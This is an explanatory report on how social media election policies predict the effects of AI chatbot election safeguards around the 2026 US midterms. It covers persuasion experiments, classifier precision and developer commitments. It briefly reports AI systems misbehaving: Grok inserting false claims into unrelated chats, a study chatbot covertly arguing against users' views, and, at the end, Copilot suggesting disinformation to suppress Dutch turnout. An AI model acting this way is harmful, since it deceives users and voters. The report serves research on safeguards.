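# What social media election policies predict for AI election safeguards

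## What platforms did around elections and what AI developers do now

An election safeguard is any rule, filter, training method or product feature meant to keep an online service from misinforming voters or helping others deceive them. Platforms (social media, video and search services that rank and show other people's content) have built up such safeguards since the 2016 US presidential election. Developers of generative models, AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, now have their own safeguards. Many resemble those of the platforms, such as links to official voting sites, marks on synthetic images and bans on political ads. Researchers have had years to audit and test the platform safeguards. The November 2026 midterms were the first in the US with the AI safeguards in place, so the platforms' record is one of the few sources for predicting how well they will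 work.

### Platform policy from 2016 to 2025

Foreign actors used Facebook to try to influence the 2016 election, and Fortune (2020) described the company's later measures as an effort to show the public that it was now doing more. Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, began working with outside fact-checkers in 2016. Twitter says it tightened its rules on hacked material and opened an archive of state-backed information operations in October 2018, then banned all political ads a year later.

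Most of the measures that now have an AI counterpart were in place for the 2020 election. Facebook's *New Steps to Protect the US Elections* (2020) announced that the company would accept no new political ads in the week before the vote, remove posts claiming that people would catch COVID-19 by voting, and label posts that called lawful voting methods fraudulent. If a candidate declared victory early, Facebook would add a label directing readers to results from Reuters and the National Election Pool, a consortium of news organisations. In October Facebook said it would also halt all political ads once the polls closed, with no end date.

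*Facebook reveals that massive amounts of misinformation flooded its service* (Abril, 2020) reported that between March and 3 November, Facebook labelled more than 180 million posts, removed 265,000 posts for voter suppression, and rejected political ads 3.3 million times because their buyers had not completed authorisation. About 140 million people visited Facebook's voting information hub, 33 million of them on Election Day. These are all counts of activity. Facebook had no figure for the false posts it missed, as Abril pointed out, so nobody could tell whether the 180 million labelled posts were most of the problem or a small part of it.

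Twitter labelled about 300,000 tweets between 27 October and 11 November 2020, roughly 0.2% of US election-related tweets in that period. Nearly all of them stayed fully usable, but Twitter restricted engagement with 456. *Do Twitter Warning Labels Work?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, calls the first treatment a soft intervention, which adds a label and leaves the content usable, and the second a hard intervention, which blocks people from sharing or engaging with it. Sources differ on how strict the hard intervention was. The NYU paper describes a block on retweets, replies and likes, while MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020) reports that users could still share or reply if they added a comment of their own. Twitter also took these tweets out of its algorithmic recommendations, a form of downranking, which means showing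 content less often without removing it.

Twitter also made emergency changes to its product, which it reviewed with unusual candour just after the election (Twitter, 2020). It displayed prompts 389 million times to tell users that results might come late and that voting by mail was safe. When Twitter nudged people to add a comment before retweeting, total sharing fell by 20%. But 45% of the additional comments were a single word, and Twitter restored the ordinary retweet button on 16 December. It also paused recommendations from accounts users did not follow, but reversed this change because it made no statistically significant difference to the prevalence of misinformation.

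The retreat that followed is clearest at Meta. In 2024 it had nearly 100 fact-checking partners around the world, and according to its fact sheet for that year's election, it moved posts they rated false lower in the feed by default. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of the fact-checking programme in the US and cut back the automated systems that find and remove rule-breaking posts. It replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write and rate the context that appears under misleading posts. Meta says this approach is less prone to bias. In a letter (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2026), a group of House members objected to the changes and reminded Mark Zuckerberg that he had admitted Meta would now catch "less bad stuff".

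Meta kept many of its election measures, however, including those that deal with the logistics of registering and voting. For the 2026 midterms, it again blocked new political ads in the final week, put voting notifications at the top of feeds, and promised to remove false information about when, where and how to vote (Meta, 2026). The measures it dropped in the US were mostly those that required a professional to rule a political claim false.

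### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A social media feed shows people what others have written, in an order the platform chooses, while a chatbot writes a reply for the person who asked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* draws the same contrast between chatbots and search engines, which return a list of varied sources rather than a single fluent answer.

Normally, only the user sees a chatbot's answer. It has no shares or view count, and no other reader can reply to dispute it, so measures designed to slow the spread of a post don't apply. But the developer can intervene earlier than a platform can. In 2020, about a quarter of the users who saw a tweet that Twitter labelled saw it before the label appeared, whereas a chatbot filter can act before the user reads any of the answer.

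The developer is also, for practical purposes, the author of what its chatbot writes. Other people wrote the false posts that Facebook left up, but when ChatGPT gives the wrong registration deadline, the false sentence is OpenAI's own product, and there is no original poster to label, warn or ban.

Chatbots also tailor their answers to the person asking. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it how he usually votes and which issues mattered to him, and it compared the Senate candidates on that basis. He recalled that it had previously declined to discuss politics at all, but this time it declined only to tell him how to vote. In the same story, Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher who studies AI's effects on behaviour,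 worried that people come away from such sessions more confident without having learned much.

Synthetic images and videos differ from answers. Once a user posts one, it becomes ordinary platform content that others can view, share and comment on, and the platform's rules apply in addition to the developer's.

### How many people ask

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots to get information about the election. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults on 12–18 October 2026, about three weeks before the vote. A local news summary, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), gives the breakdown. The share was 15% among chatbot users, 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Of those seeking election information, 76% wanted candidates'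 positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share, about 3% of all adults, asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. The percentages for people seeking election information are based on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points.

The 8% probably understates exposure, because someone who searches for a polling place may read an AI summary without thinking of it as using a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that six in ten adults in Pew's February survey said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Stated intentions were also higher than reported use. In a May poll of 1,892 registered voters by the firm Change Research, 15% planned to get political information from chatbots (caucusai, 2026,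 *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*).

An earlier British survey found a higher figure. The AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, equal to 13% of eligible voters, had sought information relevant to their electoral choice. The lower American figure does not show a decline, because "relevant to their electoral choice" can cover a question about immigration policy that an American respondent might not have counted as election information.

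### What can go wrong

Three harms are at stake, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

Chatbots can get voting logistics wrong. Someone who believes a false deadline may lose the chance to vote, and a correction after Election Day comes too late to help. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported just before the midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Chatbots can also mislead voters by leaving out information. In a study that CyberScoop covered, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. A voter who sees only two names may conclude that only two people are running.

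A chatbot can also repeat false claims about fraud or about a candidate, or agree with a user who already believes them, but it can equally well correct them. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections*, discusses a Brennan Center brief whose title is a question about whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. The general evidence is somewhat reassuring. The AI Security Institute ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people in the UK researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. But the issues were immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, so the trials didn't test questions about where to vote or whether the count was honest.

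The remaining harm is deceptive material that people make with AI tools. Accurate answers don't prevent this harm, because the user is the one trying to deceive voters. Recent cases in the House members' letter to Zuckerberg include an ad with a fabricated video of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, and a fake news bulletin, from days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, that showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The letter also describes "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer with millions of views whom a medical student in India invented with AI tools.

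### What the developers announced for 2026

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its plans first, on 24 April. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that appears when someone asks Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or the ballot. The banner links to TurboVote, a service of the nonprofit Democracy Works. Claude can also search the web for recent facts. Anthropic's usage policy forbids deceptive campaigning and misleading information about voting. The company uses automated classifiers to look for violations, and its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. It also trains Claude to treat political viewpoints even-handedly and publishes its own test scores.

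OpenAI followed with an announcement in late May, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* linked to pledges that large technology companies had made before the 2024 elections. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, ChatGPT goes further than a banner by including Democracy Works data on deadlines and voting locations in its answers, with links to official sources. It also shows live vote counts from the Associated Press after polls close. OpenAI takes no political ads and bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but campaigns may use its tools for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing.

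OpenAI uses provenance marking on images to record that they were made or altered with AI. The marking combines C2PA, a standard for signed metadata, with SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. A request for a picture of election interference now produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of a photorealistic scene.

In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), published on 9 September, Google promised official voting data and Associated Press results in Search, its AI summaries and the Gemini chatbot. Google uses SynthID to mark media made by its models. It also said it was adding protections against misleading election images, but didn't explain what they were. All three companies depend on Democracy Works for voting logistics. This is sensible, but an error in its data could reach users of all three chatbots.

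The other large developers published much less. Meta's election statement covers ads, labels and notifications on Facebook and Instagram, but not its Meta AI chatbot. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found in June that Microsoft had apparently not updated its commitments from the previous cycle, and that xAI, the maker of Grok, had no clear elections policy. These gaps matter despite the companies' low profile in the debate. Gottfried and colleagues found that Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI were the most used chatbots in the US after ChatGPT and Gemini, while about one adult in ten or fewer used Claude, which has some of the most detailed commitments.

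Most of what the developers announced has a recognisable ancestor on the platforms:

| Platform measure | Counterpart in a generative model | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voting information hubs and notifications | Redirect (a banner, link or sentence that sends the user to an official or nonpartisan source), or official data inside the answer | TurboVote banner in Claude; Democracy Works data in ChatGPT |
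| Removing or blocking posts that mislead voters | Refusal (declining to answer or to make something) | Anthropic's rules against misleading information about voting |
| Downranking posts that fact-checkers rate false | Choosing which sources the model relies on | Official voting data in Gemini |
| Labels on disputed posts | A correction or caution in or beside the answer | Anthropic's sample banner, which warns that Claude's information may be out of date |
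| "AI info" labels on synthetic media | Provenance marking | SynthID and C2PA on OpenAI's images |
| Pauses and bans on political ads | Bans on political ads and mass campaign messaging | OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT |
| Removing networks of fake accounts | Closing accounts and investigating coordinated abuse | Threat intelligence teams at Anthropic and Google |
| Prompts that slow resharing | None | None |

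Some AI election measures resemble their social media counterparts more closely than others. A political ad ban is much the same on ChatGPT as it was on Twitter. A refusal resembles a blocked post only loosely, because the platform blocks something that already exists, while a chatbot user can rephrase the request and try again. A few AI measures have no real precedent on social media. For example, an image generator can respond to a request for a misleading photograph by producing a cartoon of the same scene, an option Facebook did not have when it removed or labeled misleading photographs.

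## How to tell whether a platform finding applies to a chatbot

A platform safeguard and a chatbot safeguard can look alike but work through different mechanisms. A developer therefore has to check each platform finding before applying it to a chatbot, and four questions cover most of what to check.

### A test in four steps

1. What did the measure act on? It may have changed what people saw (exposure), what they made of it (belief), what they passed on (sharing) or what they could get at all (access). These can come apart. A warning label may leave a false post with as large an audience as before and still make fewer people believe it.
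2. Does a chatbot have that channel? People read a chatbot's answer and may believe it, and the developer can withhold it, so exposure, belief and access all have counterparts. Sharing mostly doesn't, except when users post the images they have made.
3. Could the target go elsewhere? The target is whoever or whatever the measure tries to stop. Displacement is the movement of blocked content or users to another service or tool, and it can cancel out a measure that works perfectly on the service that applies it.
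4. How did anyone establish the outcome? In an experiment, researchers assign the measure at random, so the groups differ only by the measure and by chance. A natural comparison sets the cases that a platform chose to treat against the rest. A company claim is often just a count of labels or removals.

A platform finding doesn't apply to a chatbot if the policy worked through a channel the chatbot lacks, however good the study. If people can avoid the policy by going elsewhere, or the study measured its effect poorly, the finding still counts, but as weaker evidence. Facebook's 2020 voting information hub gave people access to official information. A chatbot can do the same, and a voter looking for a deadline has no motive to evade it, so the idea carries over. But Facebook's count of visitors doesn't show whether the hub helped anyone register who wouldn't have otherwise.

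### Trump's flagged tweets

*Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) is a good case for the test because its result is easy to misread. The study followed 1,149 political tweets that Trump posted between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021, the day Twitter suspended him. Twitter had left 830 of them alone, put a warning label on 303 and applied its hard intervention to 16. The researchers looked only at Trump because he accounted for most of the flagged tweets. If they had included other politicians, comparing flagged tweets with unflagged ones would largely have meant comparing Trump with everyone else.

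The hard intervention worked as Twitter intended. It came within about an hour on average, and retweet counts then stopped rising. The labels appear to have failed. For two hours, labelled tweets gained retweets at about the same pace as unlabelled ones, but they kept spreading for longer and ended up with more retweets and likes.

The team also searched public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit for the same messages. Messages that Twitter had blocked appeared in more posts on all three services than those it had labelled or left alone. They also drew more engagement on Facebook, and on Reddit they appeared in communities with over five times as many followers. On Instagram, however, they got the fewest engagements, even though its rules resembled Facebook's.

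The data do not support the claim that labels backfire or the claim that blocks merely move a message to other platforms, as Sanderson and colleagues make clear.

Twitter labelled disputed claims about the election rather than a random sample of tweets, and it did so in the weeks when Trump's followers probably cared most about those claims. Such tweets might have spread further than a routine endorsement even without a label. This would be a selection effect, a misleading comparison that arises because treated cases already differed from untreated ones. We can't tell from the retweet counts whether the label limited the spread of these tweets or drew attention to them.

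An earlier analysis by the same group, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, used 36,218 tweets by politicians and political organisations from the first half of November 2020. Trump's labelled tweets spread more than his unlabelled ones, but among other accounts, labelled tweets spread less. If labels reliably attracted attention, they should have done so for a member of Congress too. Trump's followers may have taken the label as a provocation while other people's followers didn't, but a simpler explanation is that both comparisons mostly reflect which tweets Twitter chose to label.

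There are two further problems with using the label result. Twitter put an extra screen in front of anyone who tried to retweet a labelled tweet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the label's effect. The comparison also measures retweets, whereas experiments on warning labels measure belief directly.

The success of the blocked messages on Facebook and Reddit has at least three explanations. People may have posted the messages there because Twitter had blocked them, which is displacement in the strict sense. They may have reposted them in protest. Or the messages may simply have had more appeal and would have spread widely on Facebook whatever Twitter did. Sanderson and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations with their data. The blocked tweets were gaining retweets faster than the others in the first hour, which favours the third explanation. There were also only 16 of them, so one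 or two very popular messages could change the average a lot. To show displacement, a researcher would need something like a jump in Facebook posts just after each block, compared with equally popular messages that Twitter left alone.

### The 15% estimate

Nobody can rerun November 2020 with the labels assigned at random. Later researchers tried for the next best thing, a synthetic control, which builds an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. For each Trump tweet that Twitter flagged, they counted how many tweets per minute appeared about the same false story, such as dead people voting. They then blended the counts that followed his unflagged tweets, using the same story where they had enough cases, until the blend matched the flagged case over the first 20 minutes. They assumed that most flags went up after that point. From then on, the blend stands in for a world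 in which Twitter did nothing, and the effect is a ratio:

φ = (actual tweets per minute in the second hour) ÷ (tweets per minute in the blend)

The average logarithm of φ came to −0.167. Since e^(−0.167) is about 0.85, Twitter's actions cut the flow of misinformation by about 15%.

Results varied widely around the average. The flow fell relative to the blend after 55 of the flagged tweets and rose after 30, including a 1,600% rise after one labelled tweet in early December. When Twitter restricted the tweet instead of only labelling it, the flow fell in five of six cases. That is a small sample, but like the retweet counts, it suggests that blocks work more dependably than labels.

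The 15% is a better guide than the raw comparison, but it is still uncertain. The researchers had to guess when the warning labels appeared. Even if a rumour Twitter flagged and one it ignored matched over 20 minutes, they might have faded at different rates without the label. The count also covers only Twitter, so a rumour that moved to Facebook would register as a success.

The finding that labelled tweets kept spreading doesn't help a chatbot developer, because it concerns sharing. The finding about blocks is more helpful, because blocks and refusals both restrict access. It suggests that a chatbot that consistently refuses will stop the material on its own service, though the total amount in circulation may not change. If anything, a refusal is easier to get around than a block. Someone who wanted to keep a blocked tweet circulating had to copy it and find a new audience for it, while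 a user whose request Claude declines can paste the same words into another chatbot.

### Where displaced users go

Displacement can help voters. Someone who gets no answer about a polling place and turns to the county website spends an extra minute but gets a better source. The effect depends on where people go, and some of the best measurements of this come from experiments that Meta and outside academics ran during the 2020 election.

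For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for a fee. They paid a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay away for one week. Among participants who let the researchers track their apps, those who left Facebook spent about 8 more minutes a day on services such as YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, 2 more on Instagram and 1 more on news apps. This replaced about a quarter of the 43 minutes a day that the comparison group spent on the Facebook app. For those who left Instagram, other apps replaced more than half of the lost time.

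The people who left didn't make up for the political news they missed. Both groups reported getting political information about once a week less often than the comparison group, which averaged 26 times a week.

A milder change may drive fewer people away. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises two other experiments from the same project. Users whose feeds switched to chronological order spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, but users who only had reshared posts removed from their feeds showed no significant move to other platforms.

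If chatbots resemble feeds in this respect, a chatbot that refuses all political questions will send some users to services with looser rules and few to news sites. This is a guess, because people open a feed with nothing particular in mind but come to a chatbot with a question, so they may look harder for an answer.

### Does conversation break the analogy?

So far the test has treated a chatbot as one more place where people come across content. A critic could object that a chatbot, unlike a post, can argue back when a reader has doubts, in private and for as long as the reader likes. On this view, the effects of social media don't help predict the effects of chatbots, and safeguards modelled on those for feeds will miss the main danger.

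The effects of social media look small. Allcott and colleagues measured most of them in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Leaving Facebook reduced hostility between the parties by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The results rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations on people's confidence that the election was legitimate, and larger than about 1.6 percentage points on turnout. Political participation fell more clearly, by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because people posted about politics and signed petitions online less often. Knowledge of recent news fell by 0.098. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a deactivation study from the 2022 French presidential election, also found that knowledge fell.

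Leaving Facebook may have lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote among participants by 1.16 percentage points, which would matter in a close race. However, the effect narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set in advance.

The people in these studies accepted $150 to leave Facebook for a few weeks while everyone around them stayed, so the results can't show what an election without Facebook would look like. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the project, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

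Experiments on AI dialogue have found much larger effects. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that a brief chat with an AI moved potential voters in the US, Canada and Poland towards the candidate they liked less (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*; Science Media Centre Spain, *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*). The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not recur in a real campaign.

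*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports a much bigger set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from UK adults. Each participant rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models told to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, and would move by an estimated 15.9 points with the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

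The same experiments support the critic's central point. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one on US issues. The British result deserves more weight because of its sample sizes and because both models showed the advantage.

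Newer models are even more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. But when the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

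Comparing these figures with the Facebook results can't show that chatbots are many times more powerful, because the studies measured different things. Leaving Facebook removes posts that support many different views and partly cancel each other out, while a persuasion experiment measures the effect of arguing for one side. Paying people to read nine minutes of one-sided Facebook posts might well also produce a larger effect than deactivation did.

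Researchers in the persuasion experiments can also pay people to receive a message, but a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that people must receive a message before they can accept it, and conclude that traditional campaign methods are currently much easier to scale.

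Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with their own general-purpose chatbot. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups after four weeks of ordinary use. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a hypothetical ballot question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the effects would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

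The quiet version failed largely because it had few chances to mention basic income. The researchers chose that topic because it touches on many everyday subjects, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. Even so, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never saw a mention.

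This largely answers the critic. In ordinary use, the chatbot's effect was about as small as the effect of leaving Facebook on hostility between the parties. The outcomes are different, so the match is partly luck, but both services had small effects when people used them as they normally would.

The answer is weaker for people who ask chatbots for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. About 3% of US adults were doing this in Pew's October survey. Few people raise basic income with a chatbot, but this group starts the political conversation, so a chatbot that leaned towards one candidate would not need to raise the subject. It is uncertain whether changing their attitudes would change their votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money to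 charity, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

Displacement applies to persuasion too. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took an open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised the open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A campaign that ChatGPT refuses to help could build something comparable itself.

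### Questions without a platform precedent

The platforms' record still helps predict whether people will come across a message, get information or move to another service. It is of little use for predicting what happens once someone is discussing an election with a chatbot, so that evidence has to come from tests of AI systems.

One such question is how far a chatbot's own answers may lean politically. Critics accused platforms of bias in which posts they promoted or removed, but the platforms didn't write the posts. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use this episode to introduce their experiment. Users noticed the claims because they were out of place. A slight tilt in a comparison of two Senate candidates would be much harder to spot, particularly because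 each user sees a different answer.

A chatbot can also make a large number of claims. In the 2025 experiments, the models that made the most checkable claims were the most persuasive, and telling GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence cut the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Readers are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. A developer could therefore try shorter answers on contested political questions as a safeguard, though a short answer may also leave out something a voter needs.

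It is also unclear whether small effects add up when someone talks to the same assistant for months and comes to trust it. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and found no clear growth in effects over eight weeks. But nearly half of the participants who saw an argument about basic income first saw one in the last three weeks, which left little time for any effect to build.

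## Recognising election-related requests

A chatbot has to recognise that a request concerns an election before it can show a voting link or refuse to write a fake polling notice. Developers do this with a classifier, which is software that sorts items into categories. The classifier may be a separate filter that checks incoming and outgoing messages, or the developer may train the chatbot to do the sorting itself.

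A classifier can make two errors. A false positive is a flag on something that has nothing to do with an election, and a miss is an election request that goes unflagged. Two measures capture them:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ everything that deserved a flag

A filter that flags only messages containing the phrase "US presidential election" will rarely be wrong but will miss most of what voters ask. Widening it to flag every message would give it perfect recall, but its precision would be too low to be useful.

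### Undeclared political ads on Facebook

Facebook requires advertisers to declare their political ads, and it searches for ads they failed to declare. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) measured how well that search worked. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages between July 2020 and February 2021, and checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had marked it as political.

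Facebook had classified 72,678 undeclared ads as political. Three of the researchers read a random sample of 300 of these from US advertisers and judged 166 (55%) not to be political under Facebook's definition. Of these 166, 73 promoted ordinary products or services. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes a Las Vegas Ford dealer's ad for new cars. The three researchers couldn't agree on another 69 ads, some of which mentioned politics only incidentally, like a property listing with a candidate's yard sign in view.

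The paper reports a precision of 45%, which counts the disputed ads as correct. Of the 231 ads the researchers agreed on, 65 were political, which gives a precision of 28%.

To count misses, the team looked at plainly political advertisers, such as parties and candidates, because Facebook's rules treat all their ads as political. Facebook had missed 116,963 of their undeclared ads, for an estimated recall of 0.22. The estimate leaves out ads rejected in Facebook's initial review, which outsiders can't see, so the system as a whole probably did better.

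In the US, 0.85% of the ads from these political pages ran without anyone marking them as political, compared with between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. The US figure is low because most American political advertisers declared their ads, not because Facebook was good at detecting undeclared ones. When US political advertisers failed to declare, Facebook caught 416 of 11,356 ads, or 3.7%.

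The 3.7% figure is more relevant to chatbots because their users don't declare that their requests are political. Current chatbots would probably improve on it because they understand text far better than Facebook's systems did in 2020. Facebook also ignored easy clues, such as a page listing itself under "Politician".

Advertisers also became less willing to declare political ads when declaring them meant they couldn't run. During Facebook's ban on political ads after the 2020 election, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones. A chatbot that asked users whether they worked for a campaign, and refused those who said yes, would soon have the same problem.

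### Test ads

Researchers can test the initial review by submitting their own ads. In October 2022 the campaign group Global Witness and NYU's Cybersecurity for Democracy team sent 20 ads with false or misleading claims about the US midterms to each of TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. Social Media Today reported that half were in English and half in Spanish, and that they targeted five battleground states. TikTok approved 90% of them, according to Global Witness' *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads with blatant US midterms disinformation*. Facebook approved "a significant number", while YouTube rejected every ad and suspended the channel that submitted them.

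YouTube did much worse in some other countries. Global Witness reports that YouTube approved every test ad before Brazil's election the same year and before India's in 2024. In Ireland, it caught 14 of 16 test ads, while TikTok caught none. Both services passed a test in the UK. A good result in one country is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same company.

Global Witness repeated the US test in 2024 with eight ads, as Philstar (2024) reported. Facebook had improved since 2022, according to Fortune (2024). TikTok approved four ads despite its ban on political advertising, but said they had passed only the first stage of moderation and never ran. That objection is reasonable because a test ad can show that one stage failed without showing that voters would have seen the ad. The samples are also small. With eight ads, one decision changes the approval rate by 12.5 percentage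 points.

These tests measure recall, because the platforms should have rejected every ad. Fewer tests measure how often platforms reject ads they should allow. Le Pochat and colleagues cite one by Matias and colleagues, who submitted 238 allowable ads. Facebook wrongly prohibited 10 of them and Google none.

### Why most flags can be wrong

In the Facebook audit's US sample, 55% of Facebook's detections of undeclared political ads were wrong. If the same share was wrong worldwide, Facebook wrongly flagged about 40,000 ads, or only about 0.14% of the 29.6 million ads in the data that nobody had marked as political. Undeclared political ads were so rare that even this low error rate produced more false positives than correct flags.

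The requests that matter most to a chatbot developer are rarer still. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates, from 250,000 conversations over one week, that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules about 0.002%. These two smaller figures are rough because, in a sample of that size, they amount to only about 25 and five conversations.

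Suppose a detector catches 95% of the requests for voting advice and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other conversations. A million conversations contain 100 such requests, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 conversations:

precision = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 8.7%

Fewer than one in ten flags is correct. Raising recall to 100% would only increase precision to 9.1%. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate about tenfold, to roughly 0.01%.

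The same error rates give very different results for other targets and dates. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| What the detector looks for | Cases per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections or voting, on Election Day | 50,000 | 47,500 | 950 | 98% |
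| Elections or voting, in the earlier week | 5,100 | 4,845 | 995 | 83% |
| Requests for whom or what to vote for | 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Breaches of Anthropic's election rules | 20 | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |

A developer that reports 98% precision from Election Day could therefore have a much worse detector than it seems. Smaller elections also affect measured precision, though less. In Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, the share of conversations about politics was about 20% higher in states that held primaries in May.

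The precision a developer needs depends on what the system does with a flagged request. At 8.7% precision, there are more than ten wrong flags for each right one, so a measure is worth using only if a right flag does over ten times as much good as a wrong one does harm. A banner could meet that standard, because someone who asks about a school budget and sees a link to voting information loses only a line of screen space. A wrong refusal does more harm because it leaves the user without an answer.

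Wrong refusals would also affect mostly voters. Other election questions, such as how two candidates differ on housing, are the easiest to mistake for requests for voting advice. About 5,000 in every million conversations include such questions. If all 1,000 wrong flags were on these conversations, the chatbot would refuse one in five people who asked a legitimate election question.

A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. Suppose the developer runs a slower, more careful classifier on only the 1,095 flagged conversations, and it keeps 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. This leaves about 90 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 64%. The calculation assumes that the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic if the developer trained both on similar examples. Before a step as serious as closing an account, a person should still read the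 conversation.

### Chatbot election filters in 2024

The most thorough outside test of whether chatbots recognise election questions dates from July 2024, when Google and Microsoft were blocking such questions outright. The companies had introduced the blocks after AI Forensics, a group that audits algorithms, and the Dutch news programme *Nieuwsuur* asked chatbots for campaign strategies. When asked how to discourage Dutch people from voting in the European Parliament election, Copilot suggested spreading false information through anonymous channels, with slogans such as "the EU wants to ban our cheese".

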